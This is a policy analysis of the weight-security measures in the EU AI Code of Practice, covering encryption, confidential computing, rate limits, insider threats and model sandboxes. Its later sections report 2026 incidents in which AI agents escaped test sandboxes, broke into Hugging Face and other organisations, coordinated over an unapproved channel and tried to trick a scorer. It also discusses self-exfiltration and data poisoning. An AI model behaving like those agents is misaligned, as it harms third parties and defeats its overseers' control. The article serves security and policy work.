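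A company could not soundly replace alerts about copying with a quarterly review of the access logs, because the objective is to prevent copying to devices the company does not manage. The review might show that someone had copied the weights, but by then the company could not get them back.

Some objectives require "prevention" and others only "reduction of the risk". The Security Goal gives both terms a practical meaning, which they need because no measure stops every theft and almost any measure reduces the risk a little. A substitute measure has to work against the attackers in that goal, who include insiders and at least ten professionals with EUR 1 million.

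Five of the listed mitigations apply only "as appropriate". The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. A signatory that leaves out one of these measures therefore has to argue that the measure would not work or that the risk does not require it, and cannot rely on inconvenience alone.

### General security

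Appendix 4.1 lists protections that any large company should have. Multi-factor authentication, strong passwords and limits on shared accounts help keep intruders off the network. "Zero trust architecture" also helps, by requiring every user and device to prove its identity for each request, even from inside the office. Signatories must also filter phishing emails, set rules for removable media such as USB drives, and update their software regularly.

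The rule on removable media matters more for weights than for most company secrets. A fast portable drive can write about a gigabyte a second, so an employee could copy a two-terabyte model in just over half an hour without sending anything across the network.

The rule on updates is the vaguest of the four. RAND gives the example of LastPass, a password manager. The attackers who broke into the company first exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix had existed for more than two years, but regular updates on company machines would not have installed it on that computer.

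Updates are also becoming more urgent because attackers can compare the software before and after a fix to find the flaw, and AI models speed up that work. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A company that installs updates monthly still does so "regularly", but that may no longer reduce the risk enough to meet the objective.

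### Stored copies

The register of copies helps prevent the theft of forgotten copies. A developer accumulates checkpoints, backups and versions for experiments, and a thief needs only one of them. RAND warns that a company with otherwise comprehensive security can still lose its weights if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although the speaker expects weights to move increasingly into data centres.

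The company can also use a register to work out what an intruder could have reached, and which files it must erase to delete a model completely. To find forgotten copies, the company has to search its systems for very large files and compare the results with the register. It also has to guard the register itself, because a thief could use it to find the weights.

Appendix 4.2 also requires access controls on every device that stores weights, and alerts if someone copies the weights to an unmanaged device. An unmanaged device is one that the company's security staff do not control, such as a personal laptop or a rented server. These controls can stop an engineer from taking the files home to work on, or an intruder with a stolen password from sending them out.

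An alert can stop a theft only if the company acts before the transfer finishes. A common data-centre connection carries 10 gigabits a second and could move a two-terabyte model in 27 minutes, so a security analyst who reads the alert the next morning is too late. To achieve "prevention", the system has to block the transfer automatically until someone approves it. A careful thief may still get through by splitting the weights into small files that the software does not recognise, or by copying them to a managed device and walking out with it.

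Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it, which protects copies of the weights that leave the company's control. Appendix 4.2 requires "at least 256-bit security", meaning an attacker would need about 2^256 (roughly 10^77) attempts to break it. At a billion billion attempts a second, that would take about 10^59 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Someone who steals a drive, finds a discarded backup or records a transfer between data centres has no realistic chance of guessing the key.

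A thief who cannot read the encrypted weights will look for the key, so the Code specifies keeping it on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A TPM can withhold the key unless the computer has started with approved software. This protects the weights if someone moves the drive to another machine, but not if an intruder takes over the server while it is running normally, because the server has permission to decrypt the weights and will do so on the intruder's instructions.

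This entry is also awkwardly worded. Signatories must ensure that weights are "always encrypted" in transport and storage "as appropriate". The phrase "as appropriate" is better read as referring to the method of encryption, since a company can hardly show that leaving a leading model's weights unencrypted on a disk is suitable and necessary for reducing risk.

A computer cannot run a model while its weights are encrypted in the ordinary way, so it has to decrypt them first. Appendix 4.2 allows decryption only for legitimate use and only into non-persistent memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. Without this rule, a program might leave a readable temporary copy on a disk for months. Engineers also have to watch for less obvious copies. When a program crashes, many systems save its memory to a file for analysis, and that file could contain readable weights.

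### Weights in use

A model that serves customers may stay in memory for weeks. During that time, anyone with full control of the server can usually read the weights, however well the company has encrypted the stored files. Appendix 4.2 addresses this gap with confidential computing. In a paper on confidential inference, Anthropic quotes an industry definition of the term as protecting data in use by computing in a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment".

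A trusted execution environment is an area that the chip closes off from all other software, including the operating system. "Attested" means that the chip can prove what is running inside. A typical exchange works like this:

1. The server receives the weights in encrypted form.
2. The chip records which software has loaded in the protected area and signs the record with a secret key built into the hardware.
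3. The developer's key server checks the signature and compares the record with a list of approved software.
4. If they match, the key server sends a decryption key that only the protected area can use.
5. The chip decrypts the weights inside that area and runs the model there.

Confidential computing is especially useful when a developer rents its computers. Anthropic's paper distinguishes the model's owner, the owner of the data that users send to it, and the company that provides the service. With confidential computing, the model's owner does not have to rely entirely on the cloud company's administrators being honest, or on the operating system being free of malware. The protection fails if the approved software has a flaw that lets an attacker read out the weights, because the chip checks which program is running but does not check whether that program is safe.

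Since RAND's 2024 report, confidential computing has become practical on some chips but not others. Nvidia introduced it on its H100 chips, and published tests on single chips have typically found that it slows large language models by less than 10%. Most of the delay comes from encrypting data moving between the chip and the rest of the server. Large models are harder to protect because developers spread them over many chips, and the connections between those chips also need protection.

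If confidential computing slowed a fleet of 20,000 chips by 5%, the developer would need about 1,050 more chips to do the same work. At $30,000 each, the extra chips would cost about $32 million, not including electricity and engineers' time.

Developers also use several kinds of chip. elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* calls the landscape fragmented and reports that Google's TPUs (its own AI chips, unrelated to the TPM) do not yet support confidential computing. Anthropic trains and runs its models on TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, and Nvidia's chips. OpenAI has announced deals with AMD and Broadcom to supplement its Nvidia chips. As elsiejang1 points out, the weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that runs them.

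Researchers have also found weaknesses in the technology. In October 2025, academics published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use for attestation, and showed that an attacker could use such keys to undermine attestation for Nvidia's AI chips too. An unprotected machine could then pass for a protected one and receive the key to the weights. The attack requires physical access to a server and control of its software. Other researchers have inferred secrets from side effects such as timing or power use.

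Given these limits, "as appropriate" gives some signatories more latitude than others. A company that runs its model on chips without the feature can reasonably use other protections, such as keeping other customers' software off those machines, removing remote administrator logins and running as few programs as possible. A company that rents Nvidia chips from a cloud provider has less reason to go without the feature, because those chips have it and the people it would keep out include the provider's administrators.

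A signatory with a mixed fleet should describe in its Model Report what protects the weights on each kind of chip.

### Physical access

Signatories must restrict entry to data centres "and other sensitive working environments" to people who need to be there, and must regularly inspect these places for unauthorised people or devices. Restricted entry makes it harder to steal drives, and inspections can reveal hardware planted to record data.

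These measures also make up for some of the weaknesses in confidential computing. An attacker needs time alone with an open server to fit a device like the one in the TEE.fail attack, and a good inspection might find the device afterwards. Confidential computing in turn offers some protection against a technician who has a legitimate reason to be in the building, so using both is safer than relying on either alone.

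Physical controls don't stop a remote attacker, and their effectiveness depends on who is on the list of "required personnel". A large data centre needs electricians, cleaners and repair staff, many of whom work for contractors. If the signatory rents the site, the owner usually decides who comes in, so the signatory has to negotiate the right to set rules and inspect.

### What the December 2026 findings mean for encrypted weights

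The Code's encryption requirement looked like its most settled technical measure until 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that tests of their unreleased models had exposed flaws in part of the cryptography on which internet security depends. Each company had made its discovery independently. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate danger to the public.

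The companies did not name the affected algorithms. Neither they nor the US government has disclosed whether the findings break those algorithms or only weaken them (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called the discovery new and valid and confirmed that it concerns algorithms now in use, but declined to name them (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Experts interviewed before the joint statement had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

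The consequences for weights depend on whether symmetric or public-key cryptography is affected. Companies normally encrypt stored files with a symmetric cipher, most commonly AES, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt the data. Public-key methods such as RSA let two computers agree on a key over an open network and let a company sign software so that others can check where it came from.

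The remedy in the joint statement suggests that the weaknesses are in public-key methods, though the companies have not confirmed this inference. Anthropic and OpenAI support a faster move to the post-quantum standards, newer algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers, because these use different mathematics. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who describes this move as a transition away from public-key algorithms based on RSA and elliptic curves. The new standards do not replace AES, so adopting them would do little good if AES were the problem.

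In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented a new attack on a simplified version of the AES cipher that companies don't use. The attack works on seven rounds of scrambling in AES-128, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, whereas the full AES-128 has ten rounds and AES-256 has 14. Nothing published so far suggests that a thief with a stolen drive could read weights encrypted with AES-256.

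Weights in transit are more exposed. When two data centres use a public-key method to agree on a key, an eavesdropper who breaks that method can work out the key and decrypt everything that follows. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the US National Security Agency (NSA) has warned that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt later. Someone could record a transfer of weights today and decrypt it once they can break the method. The weights would lose value as open-weight models catch up, but those of a leading model could still be worth decrypting a year or two later.

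A developer that controls both data centres can avoid this risk by loading the same secret key at each end in advance, so the computers never have to establish one over the network. It can also send encrypted drives by courier and deliver the key separately.

Signatures may be the more serious concern, because software updates, TPMs and confidential computing all rely on them. If the unnamed weaknesses allowed an attacker to forge signatures, the attacker could pass off a malicious program as an approved update, or an unprotected server as a protected one, and then obtain the weights without breaking the encryption on the stored files.

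The Code requires 256-bit "security", which depends on the best known attack as well as the length of the key, and falls when someone finds a better attack. By the usual estimate, RSA with 3,072-bit keys provides only about 128 bits of security. According to Matishak and Martin, the NSA suggests such keys in its guidance of 2 December as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet be upgraded. If the Code's requirement covers the whole process of sending weights, including the agreement on a key, the stopgap does not meet it, and neither do many ordinary secure connections.

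ML-KEM-1024, the strongest version of the new standard for agreeing on keys, is meant to match the strength of AES-256. However, ML-KEM is one of two post-quantum algorithms in which Anthropic reported theoretical weaknesses a few days before the joint statement. According to Johnson, the weaknesses are not serious enough to stop using the algorithms. They do show why a company should be able to replace its encryption quickly. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) recommends this ability, known as cryptographic agility, as part of the transition. Software is fairly easy to replace, but the NSA warned that systems bought without quantum-resistant protection might need costly new hardware. That could include security chips with older methods built in.

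Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, and critical systems earlier. The Code sets no such deadline, but other signatories will find it hard to justify a much slower schedule for systems that hold weights.

### Access through interfaces

Most people who work with a model do not need its files. Researchers testing how the model answers, or customers who only want the answers, can use an interface, a program that passes requests to the model and returns the results. RAND considers weights easier to protect than some other secrets because most uses do not require the ability to read all of them.

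Appendix 4.3 requires signatories to authorise only the people and programs that need access to these interfaces, enforce this with multi-factor authentication, and check the permissions at least every six months. The checks catch permissions that employees kept after changing jobs and unused accounts, which intruders like because no one notices unusual activity on them.

The minimum Security Goal describes ten professionals working for "several months", so they could complete their whole operation in the six months between two permission checks. To stop them, a company should remove permissions on the day an employee leaves or changes roles and use the regular check to catch mistakes. Neither step helps if the attackers steal the password and login device of someone who still needs access.

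The interfaces can also leak weights. In 2024, researchers recovered the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20 by sending ordinary requests and analysing the detailed probabilities returned. The rest of the weights stayed secret, and OpenAI changed the service. Appendix 4.3 requires someone to examine the interfaces for data leakage like this as well as for conventional software flaws.

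A signatory can meet this requirement with a thorough review by its security team, an automated review, or both. The automated review must be at least as strict as the strictest one the company uses for other sensitive code, so a company with poor reviews elsewhere may apply poor reviews here. It would then have difficulty showing that it had reduced the risk enough to meet its Security Goal.

The last entry in Appendix 4.3 limits how many people have "non-hardened" access, meaning access to the weights without these restrictions. Suppose each such person has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of falling for a trick, losing control of their account or accepting a bribe. The chance that this happens to at least one of them within a year is about 2% with 20 people and about 39% with 500. The real risks are not known or fully independent, but the comparison shows why the number of people matters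 even if every employee is trustworthy.

Good interfaces make it easier to keep the number of people with access to the weights low. If researchers can run their experiments through a restricted tool, they have less reason to ask for the files. RAND's experts disagreed over how many people should have access, and some feared that restrictions would reduce productivity. RAND says better interfaces would reduce that loss.

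### How much a rate limit delays a thief

Appendix 4.3 suggests "output rate limiting", a cap on how fast data can leave an interface. Weights take up far more space than the text a model normally produces, so a suitable limit can allow normal use while making theft very slow.

The time it takes to steal a model is its size divided by the rate at which the thief can send out data. A two-terabyte model takes about 23 days at one megabyte a second, and more than six years at ten kilobytes a second. A thief can shorten this by compressing the weights first. Storing each weight in four bits instead of 16 reduces the model to half a terabyte, often with little loss of ability.

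| Limit on outgoing data | 2-terabyte model | The same model compressed to 0.5 terabytes | Small 20-gigabyte model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (10-gigabit connection) | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | 16 seconds |
| 1 MB/s | 23 days | 6 days | 6 hours |
| 100 kB/s | 231 days | 58 days | 2 days |
| 10 kB/s | 6.3 years | 1.6 years | 23 days |

To delay theft of the weights for six months, a company would have to keep the limit below about 127 kilobytes a second for the full model, or 32 for the compressed one. Small models need much tighter limits, so a developer that makes a compact version of its best model cannot protect that version with the original's limit.

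Legitimate users also need some of the capacity. A chatbot that writes 50 tokens a second sends each user about 200 bytes a second, so ten kilobytes a second is enough for 50 conversations at once. A service with a million simultaneous conversations sends out 200 megabytes a second, which would equal the size of the two-terabyte model in less than three hours. A limit high enough for the whole service would therefore not prevent theft, so the developer has to limit each group of servers that holds a copy of the weights.

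If each group handles 500 conversations, it needs 100 kilobytes a second, and a thief who controls one group needs 231 days to steal the uncompressed model. A thief who controls ten groups can take a different tenth of the weights from each and finish in 23 days, so the developer also has to watch for unusual output across groups. Models that produce images or video are harder to limit, because a single image can be as large as several hours of text.

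RAND found "heated debate" among its experts about rate limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both groups may be right about different systems. A text service can work under a strict limit, but a training cluster has to move checkpoints of several terabytes between its own machines quickly, so the limit has to be at the edge of the cluster. Researchers there often want to take out large files of results, and RAND's suggested cap for them, 1% of the weights' size per year, averages only about 630 bytes a second for a two-terabyte model.

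Where the company enforces the limit matters as much as the limit's size. If the limit is a setting on the server that runs the model, an intruder who takes over the server can switch it off. A separate device between the servers and the outside network is harder to bypass, though neither approach stops someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

Rate limits also do little against distillation, because the answers a competitor collects are what the service is meant to provide. A billion tokens of answers take up about four gigabytes and could be downloaded in under five days at ten kilobytes a second. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that the NSA and two other US agencies have accused China-based AI companies of using distillation against leading American models.

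### Training code, know-how and data

The final Code leaves training code, unpublished research and data sets to a company's general security. It requires companies to check training data for tampering, which protects the model from sabotage but does not keep the data secret.

Protecting weights does protect some of this know-how because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, access to a model's weights can reveal some of the techniques behind it. Protecting the know-how also gives the weights some protection, since a thief needs the model's architecture, the structure in which the weights fit together, to run it. RAND regards the architecture as a weak obstacle because a thief might infer it from the weights, and because it is small enough for an engineer to remember.

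The measures designed for weights would not work well for such small secrets. A rate limit of ten kilobytes a second would delay the theft of a two-terabyte model for six years, but a short file of training code would get out in a few seconds. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some techniques can leak through a few lines of code or a glimpse of a screen. They expect that protecting such secrets strongly would restrict daily research more than protecting weights does.

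The drafters may have left know-how out because a company cannot restrict access to the ideas its researchers discuss every day, whereas it can put weights behind a restricted interface while most researchers continue their work. Training data is a mixed case, because developers often collect it from public websites or buy it from suppliers who also sell to others.

A signatory might still have to protect some of these assets under Measure 6.2, which treats Appendix 4 as a minimum. If its code contains passwords or describes how the weight servers work, a thief could use it to reach the weights, which the signatory has to prevent to meet its Security Goal. The Code less clearly requires signatories to protect a training method for its own sake, because Commitment 6 is about access to models, and learning how to train a model doesn't give someone access to it.

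The AI Act is slightly broader than the Code, because recital 115 mentions algorithms and data sets as well as weights. The Commission could therefore ask a provider how it protects its most valuable methods. The provider could answer that the Code lists no specific measures for protecting methods, and that the recital mentions algorithms and data sets only as examples.

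## How does the Code deal with insiders, including AI models themselves?

Many defences against outsiders would not stop an engineer who works on a model from stealing its weights, because the engineer already has a login, a badge and a reason to be near them. The Code's glossary defines insider threats as "hostile operations by humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources in the organisation, and it also includes accidental model leaks. Its examples are senior managers, senior researchers, other disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and models that exfiltrate themselves.

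Senior managers belong on the list because they can order exceptions to the rules. A junior engineer has to get past the access controls to copy the weights, while an executive may only have to ask for a copy. Accidental leaks fit the word "insider" less well because nobody means any harm, but the remedies overlap. Controls that prevent an employee from copying the weights to an outside server also prevent them from doing it by mistake.

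Security rules rarely treat the asset they protect as a possible insider threat, but the Code does so with AI models. Developers let models write and run code, often on the company's own network. Any program that can do that is a risk to the network, so the rule does not depend on a theory of why a model might misbehave.

The glossary defines self-exfiltration to include both "access" to weights in secure storage and their transfer out of it. On this wording, a model that opened the stored files without permission would have exfiltrated itself even if it never transferred them.

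### The four listed measures

Appendix 4.4 lists one measure for each of four objectives.

| Listed measure | What it can catch or stop | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control access | False identities, invented careers, some criminal records | People with clean records, and people whom someone recruits or threatens after the check |
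| Training in recognising and reporting insider threats | Behaviour that colleagues find odd, such as requests for files a person does not need | Theft that looks like normal work |
| Sandboxes around models | Code that tries to reach files or networks outside the sandbox | Misuse of connections that the sandbox allows, and flaws in the sandbox itself |
| Checks of training data for tampering | Changes to data that the company has already approved | Harmful data that was there from the start and looks ordinary |

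The background checks cover people who can change the weights as well as those who can read them, because someone with write access could replace a model with an altered version. The checks do not clearly cover the staff of a cloud company that hosts the model, who are neither employees nor, in the usual sense, contractors of the signatory. The signatory can close that gap by requiring the host to vet its staff.

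Training on insider threats is harder to apply at an AI company than at a bank, because AI researchers routinely move huge files and start experiments at night, both classic warning signs. Staff may also report colleagues who merely criticise the company, especially as the glossary mentions "disgruntled employees". However, the definition of an insider threat requires a hostile operation, which complaining about safety is not. Good training would cover this distinction and the protection EU law gives employees who report breaches of the AI Act.

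The check on training data addresses sabotage. A company can detect later changes by computing a checksum, a short number that changes if anyone edits the file, when the data arrives and again before training. A checksum does not help if the data was already bad when it arrived. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could give a model a hidden trigger, whether it had 600 million weights or 13 billion. Finding those documents among many millions is difficult unless the company knows what to look for. The measure also leaves out training code, which an insider could sabotage without touching the data.

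### What background checks find

Background checks mainly address the risk of hiring a trained agent. They do less against bribery, because they usually take place before an employee has access to anything worth selling. By RAND's scores, a team like the ten professionals described in the Code is much more likely to succeed with a bribe than by getting a trained agent hired.

Even governments with far greater powers fail to detect employees who spy for others. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, passed two polygraph tests while doing it.

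Checks also produce false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people could obtain access to the weights and two of them are spies. A check that flags half of spies and 5% of everyone else would flag one of the two spies and about 50 innocent people. A company that treated a flag as proof would be wrong about 98% of the time.

Background checks still make infiltration harder. A gang with several months for its whole operation has little time to build a false career that would survive a call to a former employer. Repeating the checks every few years would also catch some later changes, such as sudden debt, but Appendix 4.4 sets no interval.

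Coercion is the hardest case for background checks. An employee whose relatives live under a hostile government may have no debts, no convictions and no wish to help it, and a check that looked for such relatives would flag many loyal people. A confidential way for employees to report threats without losing their jobs would probably do more good, as would the limits on how many people have direct access to the weights, since someone without access has little to offer a blackmailer.

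### Limits under European law

The Code does not specify what a background check should include, and EU law restricts what an employer may look up. Under Article 10 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may process data on criminal convictions only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it. The Code is voluntary and cannot provide that authorisation, and Article 55 of the AI Act does not mention vetting. To check criminal records, a signatory therefore needs authorisation under the national law of each country where it employs people. Consent is rarely enough, because regulators doubt that someone who needs the job can refuse freely.

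Where national law rules out a criminal-record check, the signatory can still verify a person's identity, qualifications and past employers. It can also substitute another measure for the missing check, such as giving new staff only restricted interfaces to the model. These legal limits probably matter more to a European developer such as Mistral than to American signatories, which can keep the most sensitive jobs in the United States.

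European law also limits surveillance of staff at work. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an employee whose employer had read his private messages. It told national courts to consider whether an employer gave notice, had legitimate reasons and could have used less intrusive means. In Germany, a works council, where one exists, generally has a say before a company introduces technology that can monitor employees.

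An alert that goes off when anyone copies the weights is easy to defend on these tests because it monitors only the files. Software that searches everyone's messages for signs of discontent is harder to defend. If that software uses AI to evaluate workers' behaviour, it may also count as a high-risk system under the AI Act, which would bring further duties from December 2027.

A company might want to bar citizens of rival states from accessing the weights. EU law forbids employers to treat citizens of other member states worse because of their nationality. It protects citizens of non-EU countries less, because the main EU directives against discrimination at work do not cover differences in treatment based on nationality. They do forbid discrimination based on ethnic origin, and a rule against Chinese citizens could come close to that if the company also applied it to Europeans of Chinese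 descent. The boundary between nationality and ethnic origin is not sharp, and in *Jyske Finans* (2017) the EU's Court of Justice held that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin.

Some governments put pressure on their citizens abroad, so the risk is not the same for everyone. But a nationality rule would miss anyone who sells the weights for money, and it would do serious harm by excluding many top researchers from the work. According to the think tank MacroPolo, about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 came from China. Assessing each person's circumstances and giving everyone only the access their work requires deals with the same risk more fairly, and also covers insiders motivated by money.

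### How a sandbox contains a model

Background checks have no real equivalent for models. A developer can test a model's behaviour, but the threat of dismissal or prison does not restrain a model as it might a person. Copies of a model share the same weights, so a bad tendency in one is likely to be in all. Having one copy approve another's work is therefore a weaker safeguard than having one employee approve another's.

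Appendix 4.4 relies on sandboxes, such as virtual machines and the isolation of running code. Developers often run models as agents, which carry out a task step by step with little supervision. When an agent runs a program, the program runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files and limited connections. The weights are normally on other servers, which compute the agent's next step and send it to the sandbox.

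An agent that escapes its sandbox leaves its weights on the developer's servers. It still depends on those servers for every step and stops when the developer shuts them down. To exfiltrate itself, it would also have to gain access to the weights, move perhaps terabytes of data past the network controls, and find enough hardware to run on. Encryption and rate limits make it harder for a model to access and transfer the weights, as they do for a human thief.

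### The containment incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet during tests of their hacking ability. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An internal research model carried out most of the activity. OpenAI had run the tests without many of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

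*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes exchanged messages through a channel that OpenAI had not approved, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers obtained by cheating.

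OpenAI learned that its agents had breached Hugging Face only about a week afterwards (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). It then disclosed the incident publicly and to the AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026).

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. According to TechSpot, the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the incidents in six of them. A spot check of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

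The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI identified 19 instances of unsanctioned action by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. AISI said it knew of no real-world harm.

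It is more sensible to judge whether an operation is "hostile" under the Code's insider rules by what the agents do than by their motives, which are hard to establish. Breaking into another company's servers with other people's credentials is hostile in the ordinary sense, whatever the agents hoped to gain. A signatory might argue that the rules do not apply to agents trying to pass a test because their operation is not hostile, but that reading would make the rules depend on motives.

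### Did any weights leave secure storage?

No public account of these incidents reports that any model's weights left secure storage, though this does not prove that none did. OpenAI's August account does not mention any theft of weights, but does not expressly rule one out. The agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster that, according to OpenAI, supported virtual machines. OpenAI does not say whether anyone could have reached weights from that cluster.

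Outside investigators did not settle the question because, as Greenblatt explains, the agreement with OpenAI left the extent of the security compromise outside the inquiry. A blog post, *…but have the weights left the server?*, argues that OpenAI should have to demonstrate that no copy of the model is running elsewhere, though it concedes that such a copy does not seem very likely. The demand is reasonable, since a signatory that keeps the register of copies and the copying alerts listed in Appendix 4.2 should have much of the evidence it needs to answer.

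In a 28 July update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it. According to its technical report, OpenAI had locked down the weights of that model's family by 23 July and later began replacing the encryption keys. Replacing keys is a normal precaution and does not show that the agents had obtained the old ones. On 29 July, after the lockdown, OpenAI found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family. A complete register of copies should make such a checkpoint easier to find.

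The AISI case is less relevant to the security of weights. An outside tester normally uses a model through the developer's interface, so the tester's agents can misbehave on the internet without access to the weights.

### What the incidents show about sandboxes

OpenAI ran its agents in isolated environments with restricted connections, the kind of measure that Appendix 4.4 lists, and they still escaped. A signatory can therefore adopt the listed measure and fall short of its Security Goal, which has to cover insiders. OpenAI concluded that companies should never assume any single control is "fully robust", and said it was adding separate layers of isolation around the sandbox and the wider cluster. RAND had called for independent layers in 2024, but Appendix 4 does not include them.

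Detection was also slow. The agents regained internet access on 8 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came on 19 July. If the agents had also had access to weights, 11 days would have been enough to send out the compressed model in the earlier example, even under a rate limit of one megabyte a second.

OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after a monitoring system detects worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An hour is much better than 11 days, but a large model can be copied out over an unrestricted connection in less time than that, so staff alerts cannot replace automatic blocking.

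People had noticed warning signs earlier. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to a test, but the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it. Appendix 4.4 requires training on insider threats, and the glossary counts models as insiders, so the training should cover agents as well as colleagues. It should also make clear who can stop an experiment.

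Disconnecting the test machines from the internet was a largely workable safeguard for these tests. OpenAI had wanted agents to be able to install software packages, which its systems fetched from outside, but it has since barred its high-risk workloads from both direct and indirect internet access. Disconnection is less practical for agents that do a company's everyday engineering, because they need access to its systems to be useful. A developer has to limit what each of these agents can reach, as it would for an employee.

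Another approach is to make models less likely to attack. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests more than a hundredfold. But restraint can fail when agents influence each other. OpenAI describes one agent in the July incident that reasoned it should not attack Hugging Face's real systems, paused, and then went ahead when another agent told it to.

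Developers also cannot keep every safeguard on during testing, because Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires them to give evaluation teams adequate access, including to the model version with the fewest safety mitigations. It also requires appropriate security for those evaluations, where a sandbox matters most. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

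Cotra (2026), one of the METR investigators, worries more about a model staying inside the company than about it leaving. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she wrote in August that in six months leading agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden operation within an AI company. She is speculating about future models, and says the agents in this incident were not trying very hard to be sneaky. Under the glossary, a model that loaded its stored weights to start an unauthorised copy would be exfiltrating itself, even on the company's own machines. But a model that misused servers where it was already running might never touch the stored files, and a defence that only watches for weights leaving the company would not detect it.

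## How should protection rise with capability, and what have developers committed to?

Measure 6.2 of the Code, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, allows signatories to stage the required security measures "appropriately in line with the increase in model capabilities". Measure 1.1 connects this staging to systemic risk tiers by requiring each signatory's Framework to describe, at a high level, the safety and security mitigations it would need once a model reaches each tier. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's current capabilities, so the Framework must also cover protections that the signatory does not need yet.

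Developers can phase in security measures as a model's capabilities grow, but their Security Goal must from the start cover the minimum set of attackers the Code specifies. Early checkpoints may need little protection, but once a theft would add to systemic risk, Commitment 6 requires enough security to keep that risk acceptable, even if the model's launch is months away.

### METR's model text

METR's example Framework, last updated on 13 August 2025, shows how a company could link tiers to security. METR wrote it from the viewpoint of a fictional developer and based it mainly on the Code. The security requirements apply before or during development, so they do not depend on when the model launches.

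| Risk | What puts a model in the tier | Security required |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | It solves, half the time, hacking challenges that take a median expert eight hours | RAND's SL3 goal |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Its guidance makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a mass-casualty weapon | SL3 |
| Automated AI research | It completes, half the time, machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or more than doubles researchers' speed | SL3 or higher, including protection against insiders and self-exfiltration |
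| Sabotage | It could undermine safety-critical work inside the company | Enough to prevent self-exfiltration |

A company can measure the first and third tiers by comparing a model's results with the time human experts need. That makes it harder for the company to argue, after an unwelcome test result, that the model has not reached the tier.

However, the security barely rises from one tier to the next. SL3 is close to what the Code already requires for every model it covers. METR presumes that a model is in the weapons tier if it does about as well on biological tests as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, all from mid-2025. Leading developers have passed that point and need a higher tier. METR suggests one for models that could bring experts up to the level of a leading state weapons programme, but leaves the company to decide how to secure them. It warns that the Code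 does not prescribe any of these tiers and that the listed measures may not be sufficient.

### Noticing a new tier in time

Signatories choose trigger points for short tests during training and must justify them in the Framework. METR's template suggests testing at each doubling of effective compute (a measure that combines the computation used with improvements in method) and at other points, such as after each later training phase.

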